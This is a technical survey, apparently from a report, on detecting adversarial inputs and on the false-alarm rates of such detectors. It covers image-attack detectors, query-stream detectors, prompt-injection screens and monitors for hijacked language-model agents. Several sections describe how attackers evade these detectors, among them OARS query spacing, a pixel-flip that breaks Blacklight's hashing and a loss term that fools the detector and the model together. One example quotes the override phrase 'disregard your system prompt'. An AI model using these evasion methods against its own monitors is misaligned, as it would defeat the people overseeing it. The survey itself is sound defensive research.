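Grosse and colleagues counted an attack as confidently detected at a given set size if the test raised an alarm on all 200 random sets of that size. On MNIST, confident detection required sets of 50 images for FGSM, 100 for the saliency-map attack and 10 for an attack on a linear classifier. About 5% of clean sets caused false alarms, as expected from the threshold. One attack, which targeted a decision tree and changed about one pixel per image, went undetected even in sets of 500.

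The test succeeded against attacks that made large changes to the inputs. FGSM altered each MNIST pixel by 0.275, more than a quarter of the brightness range. The test also detected FGSM in a collection of Android apps, but the features there are all 0 or 1 and FGSM produced values in between, so a simple check for invalid values would have detected it too.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own, subtler attack. The test did not detect the attack on 100 MNIST images or on all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial inputs.

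Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10, traced it to three weaknesses in the test, and modified the test to address them. The similarity measure compared raw pixels and its bandwidth was untuned, so they added the classifier's inner activations and tuned the measure on part of the suspect data. The shuffling step assumed that the inputs in a set were independent, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph. Such near-copies can cause a test that uses ordinary shuffling to detect differences that don't exist, so they replaced shuffling with a resampling method that allows for dependence.

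The new test detected attacked sets more often than the alternatives for all six attacks tried, on sets of 500 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. On two other image collections, it flagged about 5% of clean sets, as intended. Gao and colleagues dropped versions built on LID and Mahalanobis distance because they flagged far more than 5% of clean CIFAR-10 sets.

They also tried an attack designed to fool both the classifier and a simplified version of the test. It fooled the classifier 61% of the time, compared with 100% for an ordinary attack, and the full test still detected it. The full test is harder to target because the defender retunes it on each suspect set. But the tuning used 500 images from the suspect source in addition to those tested, and many defenders will not have that many.

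### Density and coverage

*Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches* (Venkatesh and Steinbach, 2022) borrows two measures, density and coverage, from research on computer-generated images. The defender draws a sphere around each reference image, just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour in the reference set. Density is the average number of spheres a new image falls inside, divided by five. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one new image.

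If three new images fall inside 4, 5 and 6 spheres, the density is 15 / (3 × 5) = 1, which is typical of normal data. If together they fall inside 12 of the 60 spheres, the coverage is 12 / 60 = 0.2.

Venkatesh and Steinbach tested both measures on MNIST and two sets of small medical images, tissue samples and abdominal CT scans. They used the Boundary attack, which starts with a picture of the wrong class and moves it step by step toward the original, using only the labels the model returns. The table shows how the measures changed as adversarial images replaced normal ones.

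| Images and measure | 0% adversarial | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, density | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Tissue, density | 0.83 | 3.00 | 4.92 | 7.91 |
| CT scans, density | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.86 | 2.29 |
| MNIST, coverage | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Tissue, coverage | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| CT scans, coverage | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Density fell on MNIST and rose on the medical images, so a defender would have to treat both high and low values as suspicious. With FGSM on MNIST, density rose above normal for small changes, then fell, crossing its normal value again at a change of 0.38 per pixel. At that strength, a defender could not detect the attack from density alone, although coverage had already dropped below normal.

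Coverage also grows with batch size, because more images can reach more spheres, so the defender has to compare batches of equal size. Venkatesh and Steinbach did not set a threshold or measure a false-positive rate. They suggest adding a statistical test, which would provide both.

### What a batch alarm leaves open

An alarm about a batch doesn't identify the inputs that caused it. Grosse and colleagues call this the main limitation of statistical tests. To judge single inputs, they trained the classifier to recognise adversarial examples as an extra class.

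A few adversarial inputs among many normal ones may not raise an alarm. If only one of the four suspect pictures in the MMD example were adversarial, every shuffle would produce one set with that picture and one without it, so all 70 shuffles would give the same MMD and the p-value would be 1. Density has the same weakness as the averaged attributes in the tabular detector. It was 10.12 for a batch of tissue images that were all adversarial and 0.83 for a clean batch, so it would be about 0.92 for a batch with 1% adversarial images. Venkatesh and Steinbach did not test mixtures with less than 25% adversarial images.

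Harmless changes to the inputs can also produce a larger MMD than an attack does. Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.11 between ordinary MNIST training and test images, and 0.60 for the strong FGSM attack. Blurring the images instead gave 1.02, and subsampling them gave 2.16. The data that live systems receive changes often, and a camera that has gone out of focus could trigger a batch alarm more easily than an attacker could.

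### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to estimate the gradient by experiment. Suppose a model gives a picture a 90% probability of "truck". The attacker slightly brightens a small patch and sends the picture again. If the probability falls to 89%, brightening that patch helps the attack, and if it rises, darkening the patch should help. The attacker tries many such changes, takes a small step in the most promising direction, and repeats the process. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has to work near the boundary between two classes, where a small change can flip the answer.

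Such attacks can take many queries. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the average number on undefended models ranged from 17 for the Square attack on CIFAR-10 to nearly 80,000 for the HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet. The queries are also very similar to each other. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of normal images.

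Near-copies complicate a batch test but are useful evidence in a stream of queries. A stateful detector treats an input as suspicious when it is unusually close to earlier inputs, whereas most distance detectors that score single inputs treat a large distance as suspicious.

### Storing and matching queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced the approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector keeps a record of each account's recent queries. A neural network converts every picture into an embedding, and is trained to give a picture and its rotated or shifted copies similar embeddings. The score is the average distance from a new query to its nearest neighbours in the record. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause an alarm if they arrived in random order.

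When the detector raises an alarm, the operator cancels the account and clears its record. Chen and colleagues measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts it would use up. But an attacker with many accounts can continue the same attack from a new account after one is cancelled. When Li and colleagues tested the detector against such attackers, it flagged fewer than 2% of their queries, and between 78% and 100% of attacks succeeded.

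Li and colleagues' own detector, Blacklight, keeps one record for all users. Comparing pictures directly would be too slow, since it took 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others. Blacklight instead reduces each picture to a fingerprint of 50 numbers:

1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs. For larger pictures the runs are 50 values long.
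3. Combine each run with a secret value and apply a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random. Identical runs give identical numbers, and nobody can easily work back from the number to the run.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than a set count of these numbers with any stored fingerprint.

If an attacker changes one value enough to alter its rounded version, at most 20 of the 3,053 runs change. On average, this affects about one number in the fingerprint for every three such changes, so the two fingerprints still match almost completely. The operator can delete the fingerprints every day to save storage.

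Blacklight detected all five attacks that Li and colleagues tried, usually after two to six queries, but the Boundary attack took up to about 40 on average. When the system rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded. Wang and colleagues later found that Blacklight needed 238 queries on average to detect the Boundary attack on ImageNet, and 4% of attacks succeeded.

Wang and colleagues' detector, AdvQDet, compares embeddings instead of hashes. It uses the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The researchers trained the encoder further to give similar embeddings to altered copies of a picture, including some they had attacked with PGD. AdvQDet flags a query if the cosine similarity between its embedding and any stored embedding is above 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the size of the pictures.

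In tests with seven attack methods and five image collections, AdvQDet detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, and no attack succeeded. Detection took 2.66 queries on average, close to the minimum of two, since the first query has no earlier query to match.

Each embedding takes 2,048 bytes, so storing 100 million queries takes about 191 GB, or half that at lower numerical precision. Comparing one query with a million stored ones took 8.3 milliseconds on a graphics card. At that rate, a full search of 100 million would take about 0.8 seconds, although indexing can speed it up.

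### Innocent queries that look alike

Wang and colleagues did not include a false-positive rate among their performance measures. They suggest answering a flagged query with the stored answer to the earlier, similar one, which gives an attacker no new information and lets an ordinary user carry on. But the stored answer may be wrong for the new picture, for example if a person has just walked into view of a security camera.

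Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper limits on detection that depend on the trade-off between catching attacks and raising false alarms. A looser definition of "similar" catches attackers who make their queries less alike, but also matches more innocent pictures. How severe this trade-off is depends on how the detector represents pictures and how varied the normal ones are.

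Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tried to ease the trade-off with a second signal, how the model's answers change over time. In the first phase, their detector groups similar queries by comparing randomly chosen runs of coarsely rounded pixels. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second phase takes the class that the model predicted for the first query and examines the probability that the model gave that class in each query, in order of arrival.

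An attack uses each answer to choose later queries, so this probability tends to drift. For a fixed camera it should mostly jump about at random. Lee and colleagues separate the two cases with the Ljung-Box test, which measures whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. In its simplest form, which compares only adjacent values, the statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) · r₁² / (n − 1)

Here *n* is the number of queries and r₁ is the correlation between each value and the next. If the probability falls by the same amount with every query, five queries give an r₁ of 0.4, a Q of 1.4 and a p-value of about 0.24, while 15 queries give an r₁ of 0.8, a Q of 11.7 and a p-value of about 0.0006. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.025, so it would miss this steady fall after five queries and detect it after 15.

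Lee and colleagues compared their detector with Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries. The table shows how many of 100 sequences each detector flagged, with CIFAR-10 first and ImageNet second.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Random pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
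| One picture with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The two-phase detector caught every attack and avoided false alarms, whereas Blacklight could do only one or the other. But the two-phase detector was tested on only 300 clean sequences per data set, so its actual false-positive rate could still be about 1%. Ordinary video of a sunset or a slowly approaching car might also make the model's answers drift steadily.

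The paper's headline false-positive rate of at most 6% comes from another test and is hard to interpret. The paper defines the true-positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were part of an attack, and the false-positive rate as the share that were not. Under these definitions the two rates must add up to 100%, but the reported figures do not.

The second phase also delays detection. The detector took an average of 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The Square attack needed an average of 17 queries on Wang and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 model, so a fast attack could finish before it is detected.

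The method used no more than about 25 MB of memory in tests with streams of roughly 30,000 queries. AdvQDet's embeddings for that many queries would take about 61 MB, so the gap between the two methods is much smaller than the 191 GB figure suggests.

### Attackers who space out their queries

An attacker who knows about a stateful detector can try to make the queries less alike. Chen and colleagues proposed query blinding, in which the attacker transforms each picture before sending it and uses the reply to infer the model's output for the original. They reported that their detector withstood it.

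A later method, OARS, was more successful. The attacker first sends test queries to learn how different two pictures must be to avoid a match. The attacker then makes changes of about that size and replaces any query that the detector rejects. Wang and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and limited each to 100,000 queries. Success rates against Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 ranged from 53% to 100%, depending on the attack. Against Blacklight, they ranged from 92% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and from 37% to 93% on ImageNet.

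With the Boundary attack on CIFAR-10, Blacklight raised its first alarm after about three queries, yet every attack eventually succeeded. An attacker whose query is rejected learns that it was too similar to an earlier one and can try again from another account.

None of the OARS attacks succeeded against AdvQDet, which detected them after about three queries. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the exact encoder and altered each picture to change its embedding. This lowered the similarity scores slightly, but at least one of the first five queries still crossed the threshold.

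Lee and colleagues found a simpler way to evade Blacklight. They changed one randomly chosen pixel value in each run by a full rounding step, up or down. Nearly every run then produced a different hash, so the fingerprints no longer matched even though the pictures still looked alike. With this change, the Boundary attack evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings.

Lee and colleagues argue that evading their detector requires too much visible noise. The detector rounds pixels more coarsely than Blacklight and adds secret randomness, so small changes seldom prevent a match. When they added OARS to HopSkipJump, the attack ended up using random changes of up to 13.7 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet, about twice as much as against Blacklight. Neither HopSkipJump nor the Boundary attack then succeeded within 50,000 queries on any of the 20 pictures tried from each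 data set. They accept that this doesn't rule out a slower attack.

The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence because the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight in this experiment, but always succeeded in Wang and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues' versions of the attacks may have been less effective. The ImageNet result is more informative because the attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of pictures there.

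The argument about noise is also incomplete, because an attacker may only need the final picture to look normal to a person. Noisier queries give less precise information about the model, so they may lengthen the attack without visibly altering the final picture. The experiments with OARS also covered only the first phase of the detector. An attacker might weaken the second phase by sending queries in a different order, since the many small tests that make up one gradient estimate do not depend on each other.

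### Attacks without a visible sequence

An attacker who prepares an adversarial input on another model may need to send only one query. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors cannot catch such attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked commercial systems with pictures prepared this way. An attack is easier to catch if the attacker prepares the picture on another model but then refines it with repeated queries. AdvQDet detected one such attack on image-captioning models within three attempts.

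An attacker can spread queries over many accounts to hide the sequence from a detector that keeps a separate record for each account, such as Chen and colleagues'. A shared record prevents this, but it can match innocent users with each other. If thousands of people upload the same popular photograph, their fingerprints will be identical. Deleting old fingerprints limits such matches and saves memory, but it lets an attacker evade detection by spreading the attack over several days.

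## How many alarms would be false on a live system?

A live system may receive thousands of normal inputs for every adversarial one, so even a detector that rarely flags a normal input can raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### From detection rates to precision

Suppose a system receives N inputs and a share π of them are adversarial. A detector with a true-positive rate of T and a false-positive rate of F raises N · π · T true alarms and N · (1 − π) · F false ones. Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

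precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If one million inputs include 100 attacks, the share of attacks, π, is 0.01%. A detector that catches 95% of attacks raises 95 true alarms, and its false positive rate determines how many false alarms it raises on the other 999,900 inputs.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
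| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

The false-positive rate must fall to about 0.01%, or one normal input in 10,000, before about half the alarms are real. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of normal and adversarial inputs, 95% of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be real.

Lowering the false-positive rate improves the ratio of true alarms to false ones far more than raising an already high detection rate. That ratio is (T / F) × π / (1 − π), where T is the detection rate, F is the false-positive rate and π is the share of inputs that are adversarial. Raising detection from 95% to 100% improves the ratio by about 5%, while halving the false-positive rate doubles it. Most of the detectors in earlier sections had false-positive rates of a few percent. Feature squeezing, for example, flagged 8.3% of normal ImageNet pictures,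 which would mean about 83,000 false alarms per million normal inputs.

AUC hides this problem for two reasons. It compares a random adversarial input with a random normal one, so the base rate doesn't affect it. It also averages over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range.

Suppose every attack scores higher than 99.9% of normal inputs but lower than the remaining 0.1%. The AUC is then 0.999, but about 1,000 normal inputs out of the million score higher than any attack. An analyst who started with the highest scores would review about 1,000 false alarms before reaching an attack, and no threshold would give a precision above about 9%.

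### Measured detectors, assumed attack rates

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a web browser. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a page or message that it reads (indirect prompt injection). Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

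Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. Each detector scored the records of finished sessions. The researchers measured each detector's true-positive and false-positive rates and used the formula above to calculate what its precision would be if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
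|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the tools used and general behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Recurrent network on the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

AlignmentCheck is a published prompt with which a language model checks whether each of an agent's actions serves a goal the user did not set. For the other two detectors, the researchers chose thresholds that caught 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data.

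If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the logistic regression would correctly flag about 15 out of 1,000 sessions and wrongly flag 188. If only 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.004. The recurrent network's AUC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision at the 2% rate is three times as high because it flags far fewer normal sessions.

The benchmark also affects which version of AlignmentCheck raises more false alarms, and the order on AgentDrift was reversed on AgentDojo, which consists of recorded runs of commercial models. At the same assumed attack rate, AlignmentCheck's precision on AgentDojo was 0.320 with Claude and 0.096 with Llama.

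In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar drop in precision for detectors that screen prompts before they reach a language model. Their best detector, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, had an AUC of 0.998. Its precision was 0.893 with nine harmless prompts for every attack, 0.431 with 99, and 0.070 with 999.

Both teams calculated these precisions from error rates on test data and assumed the attack rates. Neither team counted alarms on a live system. The arithmetic is sound, but precision on a live system could differ greatly if the attack rate or the false-positive rate is different there.

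### Harmless inputs that resemble attacks

A detector's false-positive rate varies with the kind of normal input. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts but 31% of harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar subjects. The researchers took the second group from public collections and selected prompts by topic, not by whether a detector had flagged them.

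If 5% of a system's harmless prompts were of this kind, the overall false-positive rate would be 0.95 × 1.24% + 0.05 × 31.4% = 2.75%. That is more than twice the rate for ordinary prompts alone, so precision would fall by more than half when attacks are rare. These prompts would cause more than half of the false alarms. A company that sells security software would probably receive many more of them than one that sells shoes.

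Some of these errors occur because questions about attacks share words with attacks. For example, a simpler detector based on word frequencies assigned a 72% probability of attack to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Prompts phrased as instructions, such as a request to act as some character, also caused errors. The DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of the security-related prompts with such phrasing and 25% of those without it.

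A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, the detector gave 32% of the harmless security-related test prompts a score of at least 0.9, and 63% a score of at most 0.1. Few scored in between, so moving the threshold within that range would have changed few results. Shire and Kim tried every threshold in five training runs, but could not get the false-positive rate on the public security-related prompts down to 10% while keeping the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a balanced test, at 0.95 or more.

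Adding harmless examples to the training data helped only with similar examples. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts that they had written to resemble attacks. The false-positive rate on other prompts written in the same way fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A defender who tested the retrained detector only on home-made examples would wrongly conclude that retraining had solved the problem. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples from the public collections, which might work better.

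The effect was also large for hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The 0.076 in the table is the precision when 27% of harmless sessions are hard negatives, as in the test data. That share is not an estimate for any real system.

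The detector also flagged 22% of sessions in which an attacker had planted instructions but failed to hijack the agent. An analyst looking for damage to repair would count these as false alarms, but one who wants to know who is attacking would find them useful.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold set on a sample of normal inputs depends on the few highest scores. If the defender aims for 1% false positives and has 399 normal inputs, only about four score above the threshold. Even if future traffic came from the same source, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%.

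A false-positive rate of 0.01% requires far more data. The defender needs a million normal inputs to have 100 above the threshold, which would usually put the true rate within about 20% of the target. If the defender takes these inputs from unlabelled logs, they may include attacks. High-scoring attacks will push the threshold up, and the detector will miss more attacks later.

A small test set has the same limitation. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, which used the words in each session, flagged none of 825 harmless sessions and had an AUC of 0.999. Zero alarms in 825 sessions is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, if one session in 10,000 were an attack, only about 2% of alarms would be for real attacks.

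That detector's low false-positive rate also depended on quirks of the data. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones, because the program that wrote the sessions used different templates for the two groups. When the researchers applied the detector to AgentDojo, its AUC was 0.520.

A detector's false-positive rate can miss its target even on data of the same kind as the data used to set its threshold. Bhusal and colleagues set thresholds for five detectors at intended rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, then plotted the actual rates on new test images against the intended ones. They warn that a detector is very unlikely to have the same rate on the test images as on the data used to set its threshold. One of the five, PASA, measures how noise changes a model's output. It had better actual rates than the other detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet,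 but another noise-based detector had the lowest rates on CIFAR-100.

Detection rates are hard to compare when detectors have different actual false-positive rates. At thresholds meant to give 1% false positives, MagNet, which rebuilds each image and measures the error, caught 98% of one set of FGSM images on a CIFAR-10 network, while PASA caught 16%. But Bhusal and colleagues say that MagNet's high detection rates on that network came with high actual false-positive rates, so the two detectors were not equally strict.

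The tests also used only normal images that the network had classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, the network misclassified 36% of normal images, and a live system would receive such images too. If their scores are more unusual than those of correctly classified images, the detector will raise more false alarms in use than in the test.

### When the traffic changes

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the thresholds of three publicly available prompt-injection detectors to give a 1% false-positive rate on 399 clean prompts, then ran the detectors on other harmless inputs with the same thresholds. The table shows the share of these inputs that each detector flagged. The two versions of Prompt-Guard-2 have 86 million and 22 million parameters.

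| Harmless inputs | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary prompts from a jailbreak test set | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Prompts containing words typical of attacks | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

All three detectors look equally strict on the clean prompts, but their false-positive rates on emails and tables differ by a factor of almost 15. ProtectAI-v2 had the lowest rate on one new kind of input and the highest on the other two, so the choice of detector depends on the traffic it will receive. At these strict thresholds, the detectors also missed between 53% and 84% of attacks in the collection that supplied the clean prompts.

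New inputs can raise the false-positive rate even when they do not resemble attacks. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of tools from their detectors to simulate an organisation adopting new software. As the share of familiar tools fell from 100% to zero, the logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the recurrent network's from 4.5% to 74%.

The cause was partly technical. The recurrent network had a code for unknown tools, but that code never appeared in the training sessions, so the network never learned what it meant. Hiding a fifth of the tool names at random during training largely solved this problem, and the false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, however many tools were unfamiliar.

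Another detector drifted even though it represented each step of a session by the meaning of its text, and so had no untrained codes for new tools. The researchers left one field of work at a time out of its training data and tested it on that field. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in medicine, coding and web browsing. In banking and email, its detection rate fell instead, to 35% and 62%. A fixed threshold can therefore flag too many inputs in some new fields and too few in others.

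A defender can watch for drift without labels by tracking the share of inputs that raise an alarm. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so this share is almost equal to the false-positive rate. In the first row of the million-input example, the share is 5.01% and the false-positive rate is 5.00%. A sudden rise in the share means that either normal traffic has changed or an attack is under way, and someone has to inspect a sample of the alarms to find out which.

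Adjusting the threshold automatically to keep the number of alarms constant is risky because the detector may miss attacks. For fields absent from the training data, Abbasi and colleagues reset their thresholds with 200 unlabelled sessions from the new field. This lowered the logistic regression's average false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, compared with 12–32% when the training data included those fields. However, at an assumed 2% attack rate, the recurrent network caught only 12–27% of attacks after the reset. Automatic adjustment could also help an attacker who sends many adversarial inputs at once, because the threshold would rise during the attack.

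Retraining the detector is another reason to reset its threshold. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The versions performed similarly at their own thresholds, but a threshold chosen for one might give a different false-positive rate on another.

### Computing costs

A detector based on neighbours needs about 100 MB to store 512 activations for each of 50,000 training images, at four bytes per number. For 1.2 million ImageNet pictures with 2,048 activations each, it needs about 10 GB, and a detector that uses several layers needs that much for each layer of the same size. The defender must recompute the stored activations for each new model and add new examples when normal traffic changes.

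Bhusal and colleagues measured the average time each of five detectors took per image on a computer with one graphics card. The last column shows how long a million images would take at that speed.

| Detector | Time per image | Preparation time | Time for a million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | 0.0007 s | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Softmax change under noise | 0.0051 s | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
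| Feature squeezing | 0.0085 s | 8 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| PASA | 0.0156 s | 15 seconds | 4.3 hours |
| Spread of pixel attributions | 0.0540 s | 53 seconds | 15 hours |

All five used between 2.6 and 2.8 GB of memory. Abusnaina and colleagues' neighbourhood graph took about 1.5 seconds per image, or 17 days for a million images. An operator can divide the work among several machines, but each user still has to wait if the system holds back its answer until the check is complete.

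### The cost of responding to alarms

Analysts' time may cost more than computing. If an analyst spends two minutes on each alarm in the million-input example, the detector with a 5% false-positive rate creates about 1,670 hours of work, or nearly 18 hours per attack found. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, the work falls to 37 hours, or 23 minutes per attack found.

The analyst must also be able to recognise an attack. This may be easy for a photograph, because anyone can see that the model has labelled a panda as a gibbon, even if the alteration is invisible. Checking a program for malicious behaviour, or a long document for a hidden instruction, may take much longer than two minutes.

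Low precision is acceptable if responding to an alarm costs little compared with the loss it prevents. If each response costs C and stopping an attack prevents a loss of H, responding pays for itself when precision is above C / H. A $5 phone call that may prevent a $10,000 fraud is worthwhile at any precision above 0.05%, so it would pay for itself even with the detector whose precision is 0.19%. If rejecting a purchase costs the shop $5 and prevents a $50 loss, precision has to be above 10%. Both calculations assume that the response always stops the attack.

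*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies similar reasoning to fake video and voice calls. The calls target people rather than models, but the arithmetic is the same. In the paper's hypothetical example, a defence stops 90% of fraudulent calls and leaves 99% of honest calls undisturbed. The defence's precision is 47.6% if one call in 100 is fraudulent, 8.3% if one in 1,000 is, and 0.9% if one in 10,000 is.

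Ho and colleagues suggest running the checks only before high-value decisions, such as large money transfers. If attackers concentrate on those decisions, the base rate of attacks and the precision are both higher there. They also note that an alarm prevents nothing if it comes after the victim has paid or if the victim ignores it.

A second check could remove many false alarms before they reach a person. Suppose another detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate examines the 50,090 alarms from the first. If the two detectors' errors are independent, about 90 true alarms and 2,500 false ones remain, and precision rises from 0.19% to 3.5%. The improvement will be smaller if the same unusual inputs cause false alarms in both. That seems likely for prompt-injection detectors, since all three that Shire and Kim trained flagged many harmless security-related prompts.

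### Documented uses

The best evidence from a live system comes from the commercial phishing detector that Vassilev and colleagues describe, which faced real attacks. Among 4,600 pages that the detector marked as uncertain, 100 were found to be adversarial. If the mark is treated as an alarm for adversarial inputs, its precision is about 2.2%. The mark also had other purposes, and analysts may have had good reasons to look at many of the other pages. The true-positive rate can't be calculated because the number of adversarial pages that the system did not mark is unknown.

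Other studies use real data but simulated attacks. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) tested a detector on 1,194 images of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands. Philips was exploring automated quality inspection, and the detector was designed to check each image before the inspection model saw it. The researchers made the adversarial images themselves with PGD, and the changes were visible. The paper reports no use of the detector on the production line.

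One method used a standard measure of structural similarity to compare each image with a plain white one. A clustering algorithm then grouped the images by this score and misplaced at most one. Another clustering algorithm separated the normal and attacked images perfectly with every set of features tried.

Two classifiers trained with the correct labels did hardly better than guessing on the same features. A classifier with labels should easily find a division that clustering finds without them, so the researchers may have measured one or both results incorrectly. Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about a production line, because a test with fewer than 1,194 normal images and no false alarms cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 0.25%, or 2,500 false alarms per million parts.

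Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA on recorded network traffic, with a model that separates normal connections from intrusions. PASA's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 against five attacks. The traffic came from a controlled test network, and the researchers created the adversarial inputs by changing the numbers that describe each connection. They caution that some altered records may not correspond to any traffic an attacker could send.

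### Official guidance

In the 2025 NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's success in bypassing ten detectors and treat detection as about as difficult as other defences. They consider three approaches more resilient: adversarial training, which teaches a model with adversarial examples; randomized smoothing, which combines predictions on many noisy copies of an input; and formal verification, which proves that a model's answer cannot change if changes to the input stay within a given limit. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and does not set an acceptable false-positive rate.

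Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their technical safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not prescribe a detection method or a minimum precision, and a provider might be able to justify other safeguards if a detector would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

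The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to those that are part of products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the dates in force.

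## Can an attacker who knows about the detector avoid it?

An attacker who knows about a detector needs an input that the model gets wrong and that the detector scores as normal. Attacks that follow a gradient already work by making some number as small as possible, so the attacker can add the detector's score to that number. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the sum becomes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_D(x′))

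Only the last term, ℓ_D, is new. It is positive while the detector's score would raise an alarm and falls to zero once the score is safely on the normal side of the threshold. By minimizing the whole sum, the attacker searches for a small change that fools both the model and the detector.

### Why evasion can be cheap

The extra requirement may hinder the attacker only slightly, as the hypothetical classifier of 3s and 7s shows. The classifier adds up 784 pixels with weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and the fixed attack changes each pixel by 0.1 to lower the total by 3.92. Suppose a detector adds up the same pixels with its own weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and raises an alarm if its total is too high. The attack's changes to 300 of the pixels lower the detector's total, and its changes to the other 484 raise it. The fixed attack therefore raises the detector's total by 0.1 × 0.05 × (484 − 300) = 0.92,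 which may be enough to cause an alarm.

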